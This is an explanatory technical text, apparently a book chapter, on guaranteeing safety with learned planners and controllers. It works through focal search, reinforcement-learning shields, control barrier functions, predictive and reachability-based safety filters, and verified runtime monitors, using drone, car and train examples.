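In route planning, the search algorithm itself can limit the harm from a learned estimate, so no certificate is needed. A planner keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored further. For each place, it stores the cost g of the route so far and an estimate h of the remaining cost. The estimate must be admissible, meaning never too high. On a road map, the straight-line distance is an admissible estimate of the distance still to drive. The sum f = g + h is therefore a lower bound on the total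 cost of completing the route through that place.

The classical algorithm, A*, always explores the place with the lowest f and finds an optimal route, but it often explores a great many places. Focal search, which Judea Pearl and Jin Kim introduced in 1982, accepts a slightly worse route in exchange for more freedom in choosing which place to explore next. The user sets a factor w, and at each step the planner may explore any place on the list whose f is at most w times the lowest f on the list. It can use any rule to choose among these places, including a neural network that guesses which one is closest to the goal.

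Let w be 1.1 and the lowest bound 100, so that the limit is 110. Suppose the list contains four places, A, B, C and D, with bounds of 100, 104, 109 and 112. The network may choose A, B or C, but not D, however highly it rates D. (If the lowest bound later rises to 102, the limit rises to 112.2 and D becomes eligible.) If the network chooses C and C is the goal, no driving remains, so the bound of 109 is the actual cost of the route.

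How much better could the best route be? The cheapest route must pass through some place on the list that the planner has reached at the lowest possible cost. The bound for that place cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest route, and the lowest bound on the list cannot exceed the bound for that place. The cheapest route therefore costs at least 100, and 109 is within 10% of it. In general, if C* is the cost of the cheapest route,

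cost of the route found ≤ w × lowest bound ≤ w × C*.

This argument doesn't use the network's estimate, so the guarantee holds even if the estimate is random or wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the network always picks the least promising eligible place, the planner explores far more of the map, but on a finite map it still finds a route to the goal that meets the same bound. The argument does require h to be admissible and the planner to revisit a place when it finds a better route there.

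The guarantee disappears if engineers use the network's output in place of h. Suppose the shortest route has length 100, but the network overestimates the remaining distance and the estimated total length is 500. A* would then accept a different route of length 499 before exploring the shortest one. With focal search, the same mistake only wastes computing time, although a robot that has to move before the search finishes still needs a fallback.

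## Building a shield for a system with finitely many states

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It learns what an action does largely by trying it, so a drone trained this way may hit many buildings before it learns to avoid them.

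*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a drone that delivers packages in a windy city. Penalties for collisions make them rarer but don't guarantee that none will happen. Engineers can instead compute a shield from a specification and a model before training starts. If the model is right, the shield can guarantee safety both during training and afterwards.

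### Computing the dangerous states

The specification is that the drone never enters a map cell that contains a building. A deadline such as "deliver the package within 30 minutes" would also be a safety property. Engineers can handle it by adding a clock to the model, so that each state consists of a cell and a time. A state where time has run out before delivery then counts as unsafe.

The model divides the map into cells, with columns numbered from west to east and rows lettered from south to north. In the part that Könighofer and colleagues analyse, the drone flies north or east, and a southwest wind may divert either move to the northeast. A drone that heads north from 3A therefore ends up in 3B or 4B, and one that heads east ends up in 4A or 4B. The model omits anything that doesn't affect collisions, such as the temperature and the destination. This can make it small enough to compute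 a shield even when finding the best route is infeasible.

An absolute guarantee must hold no matter how often the wind diverts the drone, so engineers drop the probabilities and imagine an opponent who sees each action and then decides where the drone goes. This turns the model into a two-player game, which the drone wins if it never enters an unsafe cell.

To find the cells from which the drone can win, the algorithm works backwards. It first marks the unsafe cells. It then marks every cell in which each available action gives the opponent at least one way of moving the drone into a marked cell, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Suppose the building fills cells 5A to 5D and the surrounding cells are free:

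- Round 1 marks 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4A, for example, flying north can end in 5B, and flying east always ends in 5A or 5B.
- Round 2 marks 3A and 3B. From 3B, flying north can end in 4C, and flying east always ends in 4B or 4C.
- Round 3 marks 2A, from which flying north can end in 3B and flying east always ends in 3A or 3B.
- Round 4 marks nothing, so the algorithm stops.

Cell 4D stays unmarked because flying north from there leads to 4E or 5E, both of which lie beyond the building. Cell 2A is dangerous although the building is three columns away: if the wind diverts every move north, the drone passes through 3B and 4C and hits the building in 5D. (If the drone could hover without drifting, only the building itself would be dangerous.)

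The shield is a table of the actions that cannot lead to a marked cell. In 1A it allows only north, because flying east could end in 2A. In 1B it allows both actions. Every unmarked cell has at least one permitted action, and permitted actions lead only to unmarked cells, so a drone that starts in an unmarked cell never hits the building. The unmarked cells are therefore a safe set, the largest possible in this model. The shield is also as permissive as possible, since it blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a collision. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

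### Blocking actions before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides both in a Python library. The two kinds of shield give the same guarantee if they use the same table, but they affect learning differently.

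Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do, and the agent still decides which safe action is best. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but it needs a rule for replacing blocked actions. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

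Replacing the agent's proposed actions can mislead it. Suppose the agent proposes flying east from 2B, the shield sends the drone north instead, and the drone goes on to deliver the package. If the software credits the reward to the proposal, the agent learns to favor flying east from 2B. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the drone performed. Replacement can also slow exploration, since the agent does not see the results of the actions it proposed. Choosing a substitute similar to the proposal reduces this problem.

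Learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as the shield's rules stay fixed, because a fixed shield is just part of the environment to the agent. But an agent trained with a shield may never have learned to avoid the dangers that the shield handled. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, safety is guaranteed only while the shield remains in use.

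### Allowing a limited risk

An absolute shield blocks any action that could lead to a collision, whether the collision is certain or would require three unlucky gusts in a row. In some systems it would block every action, because none is completely safe. A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities in the model and blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold ε.

Let x_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe. For any other state, it is 0 when h = 0, and for larger h

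risk_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_{h−1}(s′),

x_h(s) = the smallest value of risk_h(s, a) over all actions a.

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after action a. The shield allows a if risk_h(s, a) ≤ ε. Computing all the values takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. If no action passes, the shield needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the action with the lowest risk.

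Suppose the wind diverts 5% of moves on the map above, and h is 20. From 4C, the safest action is to fly north, which has a risk of 0.05. From 3B, flying north leads to 4C with probability 0.05 and otherwise to a cell with no risk, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The lowest risk from 2A is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. With ε = 0.03, the shield allows both moves from 2A, since the riskier one, flying east, has a risk of about 0.7%. It blocks flying east from 3B, which has a risk of about 9.5%.

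The horizon is finite because even a very unlikely event becomes almost certain if it has the same chance of happening at every step for ever. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

### Four risks that each pass the check

Könighofer and colleagues also describe a weakness of this method. In their example, an agent makes four decisions in a row. Each time, action A is harmless, but action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next decision. The specification limits the probability of disaster within four steps to 0.1.

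The shield calculates the risk of B as if the agent will always choose A afterwards, so at every decision it gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and allows B. But the agent may choose B again, and the shield doesn't count the risk already taken. If the agent chooses B four times, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Könighofer and colleagues accept this because the alternatives also have drawbacks. Banning B altogether would work here, but in other models, banning every risky action can leave the agent with no allowed actions. A shield that allows B only once has to keep track of past risks, even those that ended well. Könighofer and colleagues describe methods of this kind as conservative and hard to compute.

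Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, look for shields that do enforce the overall limit in Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models with states, actions and transition probabilities, like the one above. One of their shields keeps a running total of the risk taken, multiplying the risk of each choice by the probability of reaching it. The first B adds 0.1. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it.

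The running total is enough for a single chain of decisions, but not when chance can send the agent along different paths. Suppose the first move leads to place 1 or place 2 with equal probability, each place offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the two places respects the limit. If it would choose the fatal action in both, it is certain to crash, but its running total in either place is only 0.5.

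A shield in place 1 has no information about what the agent would have done in place 2. If it blocks the fatal action in either place, it interferes with an agent that respects the limit, but if it blocks the action in neither, it lets the third agent crash. Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some compliant agent.

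Enforcing the limit therefore means blocking some agents that would have respected it. The simplest safe option is to assume the worst about the paths not taken, but in the experiments by Heck and colleagues this allowed no more than a zero-risk shield does. Their better solution starts with only the safest actions and adds choices one at a time from a log of the agent's behaviour. After each addition, it computes the highest risk that any agent could now create, and withdraws the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. In the example with two places, it would accept the fatal action in place 1 if that came first in the log, and then reject the one in place 2.

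The shield can also grow while the agent is running. It then blocks a new choice the first time it occurs and may allow it from the next episode (a complete run of the task) onwards. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models, including a drone delivery task with 1,859 states. The table gives their results for this task with a limit of 0.2 and a greedy agent, which pursues reward and ignores safety.

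| Shield | Probability of disaster | Choices allowed | Checks per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | all | – | – |
| Zero-risk | 0.000 | 20.7% | 2,700 | 1.7 MB |
| Limit on added risk per step | 0.240 | all | 2,600 | 1.9 MB |
| Grown while running | 0.160 | 53.8% | 700 | 431.6 MB |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 65.6% | 1,600 | 228.6 MB |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 0.054 | 23.9% | 1,200 | 193.9 MB |

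The shield that checks each step separately let the agent exceed the limit. The shield built from a log allowed risk right up to the limit and blocked about a third of the agent's choices, while the zero-risk shield blocked four fifths. The log-based shield needs over 100 times as much memory as the zero-risk shield, a record of the agent's history in each episode, and a log to learn from. In most of the tests, it came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps, but not in this drone task. Its advantage also shrinks when the limit is strict. With a limit of 0.01, the log-based shield allowed 21.8% of the choices, barely more than the zero-risk shield.

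In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent must also divide the budget among the possible next states, and the expected budget after the step may not exceed the current one. An agent that starts with 0.1 and chooses B uses 0.1 × 1 on the possible disaster, which leaves nothing for later decisions. If it chooses A, it keeps the full 0.1.

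In the example with two places, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to place 1 and 0 to place 2, or the reverse. Because it commits before it knows where it will end up, the shield can enforce the limit without guesswork. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield enforces the limit and still allows every safe way of behaving. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because their shield receives information that an ordinary one lacks. Learning becomes harder, since the agent has to learn how to distribute its budget as well as how to act. Their implementation uses a heuristic for this.

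The method also works when engineers know the transition probabilities only as ranges estimated from samples. It then uses the worst value in each range, so with few samples the shield is very restrictive or cannot be built.

### Two experiments with a delivery drone

Könighofer and colleagues tested how shielding affected learning in two simulated cities. In the first, the delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone. To compute the shield, they assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held whatever that drone did. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. A pre-shield with an absolute guarantee removed the unsafe actions.

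The results are averages over five runs. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. The hard part of the task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield handled.

The second experiment had no other drone, but at each step the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the delivery drone. The wind's direction differed from cell to cell. Könighofer and colleagues compared an unshielded agent with agents behind three probabilistic shields, each with a horizon of 20 steps, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

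Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. But the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the zero-risk agent. The routes help to explain this. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, where the risk of hitting a building was relatively high. The zero-risk shield forced a long detour around the buildings. The other two shields let the drone fly between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent's route. However, the thresholds apply to single decisions, so the risk over a whole flight can exceed 3% or 5%, as the four-step example illustrates.

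Pranger and Könighofer later ran similar tests, again with five runs per setting. In one, the agent crossed ground beside lava and had a 10% chance of slipping. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In another test, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably.

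All of these tests used small simulated grids that the shield's model described correctly. They show that a shield can speed up learning when avoiding danger is a large part of the task. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states may help an agent understand its task.

### Limits on size, observation and liveness

The number of states grows quickly as a model becomes more detailed. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The software by Pranger and Könighofer lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small models.

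Even a simple vehicle can require a large model, because its position alone does not determine whether it is safe. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, add limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The shield can calculate speed from two successive positions, acceleration from three and jerk from four. One of these is the next position, so the shield has to store one position for a speed limit, two for an acceleration limit and three for a jerk limit. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, less memory is not enough. With |S| positions, |A| actions and k stored positions, computing the shield can take time proportional to |S|^(k+1) · |A|. For 100 positions and ten actions, that is 100,000 operations for a speed limit and a billion for a jerk limit.

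Applying the limits in order reduces the work, because a sequence of positions that exceeds the speed limit never reaches the acceleration test. On a grid of 541 by 121 cells with four such limits, this ruled out about 90% of the candidates in the later stages, and the computation took 24 seconds. Two methods that consider all the limits together did not finish within a minute. When the car was faster and the limits looser, the early tests ruled out nothing, and none of the three methods finished in time.

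Engineers can also compute the shield during operation, only for the situations the agent may meet in its next few decisions. This avoids a huge table, but the 2022 survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues notes that nothing guarantees the analysis will finish in time. This approach suits agents that can stop and wait. For continuous motion, engineers can divide positions and speeds into cells or use a safety filter instead.

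A shield also needs the system's current state as input. If a positioning error means that the drone could be in 1B or 2B, the shield may allow only actions that are safe in both cells. That excludes flying east, which is safe from 1B but not from 2B. If the drone could be in 2B or 3B, the shield blocks every action. Computing the best behaviour under such uncertainty is hard and in some cases provably impossible, so practical shields block more than they need to. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) extends shields to unreliable perception, and *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends them to groups of agents that each observe only part of the situation. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates a safe set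 from data when the transition probabilities are also unknown, but the method must start from a smaller set that is known to be safe.

For liveness properties, it is unclear when a shield should intervene. If the drone has to reach its destination eventually, a shield that takes over after an hour of circling may act too soon, since the agent might have gone there a minute later. Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which the shield blocks only actions that would put the destination out of reach, such as flying on until the battery is too low. The drone can then always arrive, and it eventually will if the agent keeps trying every permitted action from time to time. Without an assumption like this, the shield has to force particular actions, and one way to decide when is to assign penalties to both violations and interventions. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for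 Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different approach, which is to repair the specification so that the shield preserves liveness.

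## Filtering the commands of a learned controller

A car's speed and its distance from an obstacle vary continuously, so a table like a shield's cannot list every combination. A safety filter replaces the table with a formula or a calculation.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen et al., 2026) divides a safety filter into three parts. A fallback controller can keep the system inside a safe set, a monitor checks whether a proposed command preserves safety, and an intervention rule sets what replaces a rejected command. The system stays safe if it starts inside the fallback's safe set, the filter blocks every command that fails the monitor, and the fallback's own commands always pass.

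### A car approaching a wall

The car from the earlier example drives towards a wall at v = 20 m/s and can brake at B = 5 m/s². Here it can also accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s². Every T = 0.5 seconds, a neural network proposes an acceleration a and the filter checks it. The car then holds the resulting command until the next check. The specification is that the car never hits the wall.

The car needs v²/(2B) = 40 m to stop, so it is in the safe set if the gap d is at least v²/(2B). Testing whether the car is in this set now is not enough. At 45 m it can still stop, but half a second of coasting brings it to 35 m at the same speed, and then no command can prevent the collision. The filter therefore has to test whether the car could still stop after the next interval. During the interval it covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches the speed v + aT, from which it needs another (v + aT)²/(2B) to stop. The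 command is safe if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

At 20 m/s, this gives the following gaps:

- full acceleration needs 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m;
- coasting needs 10 + 40 = 50 m;
- full braking needs 9.375 + 30.625 = 40 m.

Full braking needs no more than the stopping distance, so it passes the check everywhere in the safe set, and the filter always has a fallback. If a command would stop the car before the interval ends, the gap only has to exceed the distance it covers before stopping. All this assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² and that the sensors measure the gap correctly.

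Now suppose the gap is 52 m and the network proposes 2 m/s². The proposal fails the check by 2.35 m, and the filters respond differently.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs the untrusted controller with a simple trusted one. A decision module predicts the state the proposed command would lead to and passes the command only if the trusted controller could still recover from that state. In the example, accelerating for half a second would leave the car 41.75 m from the wall at 21 m/s, but it would need 44.1 m to stop. The module therefore hands control to the trusted controller, which brakes at 5 m/s².

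Engineers must first compute a region from which the trusted controller provably recovers. While the system runs, the module only makes a short prediction and tests whether the predicted state lies in that region. If the prediction is right, the system never leaves the region, whatever the learned controller proposes. Aircraft already use this kind of arrangement.

However, the intervention is all or nothing. At 52 m the car brakes as hard as it can, although coasting would also have been safe.

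### Finding the nearest allowed command

A minimal-change filter chooses the safe command closest to the proposal. With the numbers above, the right-hand side of the condition is 50 + 2.125a + 0.025a². Setting it equal to 52 gives a ≈ 0.93, so the car still accelerates, at a little under half the rate the network proposed. But half a second later the car is 41.88 m from the wall and needs all of that distance to stop, so the filter, having postponed the intervention, must abruptly switch to full braking.

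Control barrier functions spread the correction over time. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the number is zero or more exactly when the state is in the safe set. In every state, some available command must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set cannot leave it.

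At each control cycle, the filter chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖² among those that satisfy the condition. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

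For the car, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2B), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a, so

ḣ = −v − va/B = −v(1 + a/B).

Full braking makes ḣ zero, so the condition can always be met. At a gap of 52 m, h is 12 and the condition becomes a ≤ 3α − 5. With α = 1 per second, the filter makes the car brake at 2 m/s². It starts changing a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² at a gap of 68 m, while the switching filter does not act until the gap is below 54.35 m. If the network keeps proposing full acceleration, the command falls from 2 m/s² at 68 m to about −2.3 after one second and about −3.8 after two.

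A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 2, the condition at 52 m permits 1 m/s², more than the 0.93 calculated above. If the car holds 1 m/s² for half a second, it reaches 20.5 m/s at a distance of 41.875 m and needs 42.025 m to stop, so it hits the wall. The barrier function theorem assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously. A computer that updates it twice a second needs a discrete-time version of the condition, or a margin.

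Engineers therefore must know the equations of motion and a valid h. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) calls constructing h for nonlinear systems with limited actuators an open problem, which is why researchers also train neural networks to propose one.

### Keeping a plan back to safety

A predictive filter needs a model and a small terminal set in which the system can certainly remain, such as standing still in front of the wall, but it does not need a description of the whole safe set. At each step, it searches for a sequence of N commands that starts as close as possible to the learned controller's proposed command, keeps the system within every limit and brings it into the terminal set. It executes the first command and stores the rest.

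At 52 m no plan can begin with 2 m/s², but one can begin with 0.93 m/s² and continue with full braking. If the next search fails because the solver runs out of time, the car carries out the second step of the stored plan, which is to brake. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) explains that the system can always follow the earlier plan into the terminal set. If the model is exact and the first search succeeds, the car therefore has a safe plan at every later step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility.

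The horizon N has to be long enough for a plan to reach a standstill. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs four seconds to stop, or eight intervals, so with N = 7 the filter finds no such plan, even when the wall is a kilometre away. Longer horizons make the search slower, and it has to finish within each control cycle. The predictive filter thus moves much of the work from the design stage to the onboard computer.

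When the model is uncertain, the 2018 method surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains the true path with a stated probability, and the tube widens with time. The plan must keep the whole tube away from danger, which guarantees safety with at least that probability. For example, if the car's position could differ from the plan by a metre at the end, the plan must stop the car at least a metre before the wall.

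### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability first determines how well the best possible controller could do. Let l(x) measure how far the state x is from failure; for the car, it is the gap to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest l that the system reaches from x when the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible. A car at 52 m does best by braking immediately, which stops it 12 m from the wall, so its value is 12. If the value is negative, no sequence of commands can prevent a failure. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest safe set, and any filter that permits states outside it is unsafe.

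For the car, V equals d − v²/(2B), the barrier function used above, so the safe set derived by hand was already the largest. Most systems have no such formula. A computer can approximate V on a grid of states by setting V₀(x) = l(x) and then repeating

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min( l(x), the largest value of Vₖ that any command can reach from x in one step )

until the numbers settle. This resembles the computation of a shield, which works backwards from the unsafe states, except that each state now carries a number instead of a mark. In continuous time the same idea leads to a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name.

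The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. With 100 grid points per variable, the car in the example needs 10,000 points because its state has two variables, gap and speed. Wang and colleagues use a car on a race track whose state has five variables (two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate), so it would need ten billion points. A drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴.

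Once the grid is complete, the filter mostly looks up values. The grid also determines the best fallback command, which is the one that increases V fastest. To interfere as little as possible, the filter can let the learned controller's commands through unchanged until the system reaches the boundary of the safe set. A numerical solution only approximates this boundary, so engineers have to leave a margin for grid error.

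*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) connects this method with barrier functions. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that the two are combined because a controller that never lets V decrease is too cautious, whereas a barrier-value function lets V decrease far from the boundary. The filter can then intervene gradually while using a computed safe set.

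Wang and colleagues recommend numerical reachability for systems with few variables and known equations. A barrier function takes very little computation to run if engineers can derive it by hand, though actuator limits complicate the derivation. For larger systems, engineers can sometimes split the problem into smaller ones or use a simplified model. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues suggest neural approximations, which need their own proof before anyone can rely on them.

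### Proving the condition for every brake and every interval

A condition worked out with one car's numbers has to be worked out again for the next car. A theorem prover can establish it with letters in place of numbers. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train at position x that must stop before a point e. The train may accelerate if

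x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

which is the condition for the car with e − x as the gap. The engineer proposes an invariant, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, and proves three statements about it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion:

1. The invariant implies x ≤ e. This is true because a stopping distance is never negative.
2. Some command is always permitted. Full braking is.
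3. Every permitted command preserves the invariant until the next decision.

For the third statement, suppose the train holds the acceleration a for t seconds. Its position plus its stopping distance is then x + vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2B). This sum grows at the rate (v + at)(1 + a/B), which is never negative while the train moves forwards and a is at least −B. The sum is therefore largest at the end of the interval, so a check at t = T also covers every earlier moment. Under full braking, a = −B and the sum stays constant, so the invariant still holds.

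The proof holds for all positive values of A, B and T. If engineers install a computer that checks the car ten times a second instead of twice, they only have to substitute T = 0.1, and the gap needed for full acceleration falls from 54.35 m to 42.81 m. When the equations of motion have polynomial solutions and the model contains no unknown functions, software can in principle decide all the statements automatically. Otherwise, a person may have to guide the proof. The tool ModelPlex then turns the proved controller into a runtime monitor. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that such monitors contain only arithmetic on measured values, so they take little computation to evaluate.

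In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used these monitors to let an agent learn by trial and error without crashing, a method they call justified speculative control. One monitor checks whether the proof permits an action. A second checks whether the system's last movement fits the equations of motion. As long as it does, the agent may choose only permitted actions, and Fulton and Platzer prove that it never reaches an unsafe state. If the movement does not fit, the agent may try any action, because the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe.

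The method was tested on a simulated car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, each learned controller was run from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The controller trained by ordinary learning crashed from 10,492 of them. The controller trained with the monitors never crashed, but it lost the car ahead from 12,375 states and followed it steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for ordinary learning. The method eliminated crashes in this test but did not produce a controller that could drive well, although the test used a simple learning algorithm on a coarse grid.

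Fulton and Platzer then made the model wrong by shifting the cars closer together at random. With a 5% chance of a shift, the controller crashed from five starting states after the same amount of training. With a 50% chance, it crashed from 41, or from 34 if the agent earned a reward for returning to states the model described. Outside the model, the guarantee no longer holds. Allowing any action then makes sense when the model might rule out the one manoeuvre that would help, but where a simple fallback such as braking is likely to work, switching to it seems more cautious. Mitsch describes monitors that do this.

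### Measuring the slope while driving

A fixed condition must hold in the worst case for anything unknown, which can make the filter very restrictive. Suppose the road towards the wall slopes downwards and adds between 0 and 1 m/s² to the car's acceleration. After coasting for half a second, the car could be moving at 20.5 m/s and slowing at only 4 m/s² under braking, so the filter must require a distance of 62.7 m. If measurements show that the slope adds at most 0.2 m/s², the required distance drops to 52.1 m.

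Feng and colleagues build this kind of adjustment into the proof. The condition contains a bound on the unknown quantity, the proof covers every value of the bound, and the filter tightens the bound as measurements arrive. Measurements are noisy, so each bound holds only with a certain probability. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the tolerated risk is one in ten million, the filter must add 2.6 m/s² to a single measurement, which makes the result useless, but only 0.26 m/s² to an average of 100 measurements.

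Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. A learned component may choose how much of the budget to use and which measurements to combine, but only without seeing the measurements' values. Otherwise it could keep the favourable measurements and discard the rest, making the bound too optimistic. For a similar reason, the filter never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle.

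The table shows results from simulations of a train carrying goods over a hill, a train on varied tracks, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another that may or may not follow the standard avoidance rules. Return is the total reward per run. The fixed shield is the same filter, except that it cannot tighten its bounds.

| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with the adaptive shield | Return with the fixed shield |
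|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train over a hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Regular tracks, noisy sensors | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot and bridge | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one, and the robot with a fixed shield never learned to cross the river. Shielding increased the computing time for training by at most 15%. The engineer still has to write a model with the right unknowns, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this takes knowledge of the particular system.

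### Chattering

A switching filter can make a car lurch. If the network keeps commanding 2 m/s² from 52 m away, the filter brakes for two intervals. The car is then 34.5 m from the wall at 15 m/s, and accelerating for half a second before braking to a stop would take only 33.35 m. The filter therefore lets the car accelerate for half a second, then has to brake again. Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering. It does not violate the specification, but it wears out actuators and disturbs passengers. Noisy sensors make it worse because the measured state crosses back and forth over the boundary.

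One remedy is hysteresis, where the filter returns control only once the system is well inside the safe set. If it waits until the gap is 5 m larger than full acceleration requires, the first braking lasts 2.5 seconds instead of one, and the car slows to 7.5 m/s before the network regains control. The drawback is that the learned controller controls the car for less time.

Barrier functions offer another remedy, because they begin to correct the command before the system reaches the boundary. Wang and colleagues describe the result as smooth, whereas Jäger and colleagues list chattering among the drawbacks of these filters, since small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. Both descriptions can be right, depending on α. With a small α the correction builds up over seconds, as in the example, but with a very large one the filter hardly acts until the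 boundary and behaves much like a switch. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, offer the same choice for safe sets calculated by computer. Their barrier function is based on how much the set would have to shrink or grow for its edge to pass through the current state, and one parameter controls how strongly the filter intervenes.

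Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the trusted controller more weight as the system nears danger. Jäger and colleagues warn that such blends are hard to certify because two sensible commands can cancel each other out.

A smooth filter can still leave a robot stuck. If the goal lies directly behind a round obstacle, the learned controller commands the robot straight ahead, the filter removes the forward motion, and the robot stops in front of the obstacle and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, along with cases in which the filtered system circles endlessly or drifts away.

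### When no command satisfies the filter

The optimisation in a barrier-function filter may have no solution, in which case the filter has no command to send. Limited actuators are a common cause. Suppose an engineer chooses h = d for the car, which seems natural because the specification concerns the gap. Then ḣ = −v whatever the command, since braking changes the speed first and the gap only later. The usual way round this is a high-order barrier function, which applies the condition a second time, to ḣ + αh. With α = 1 both times, the rule becomes

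a ≤ d − 2v.

At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, the rule still lets the car coast, although only full braking can now prevent a collision. Below 35 m it requires more than 5 m/s² of braking, so the optimisation has no solution, and by then the collision is inevitable. The mistake was to derive the rule without accounting for the limit on the brakes.

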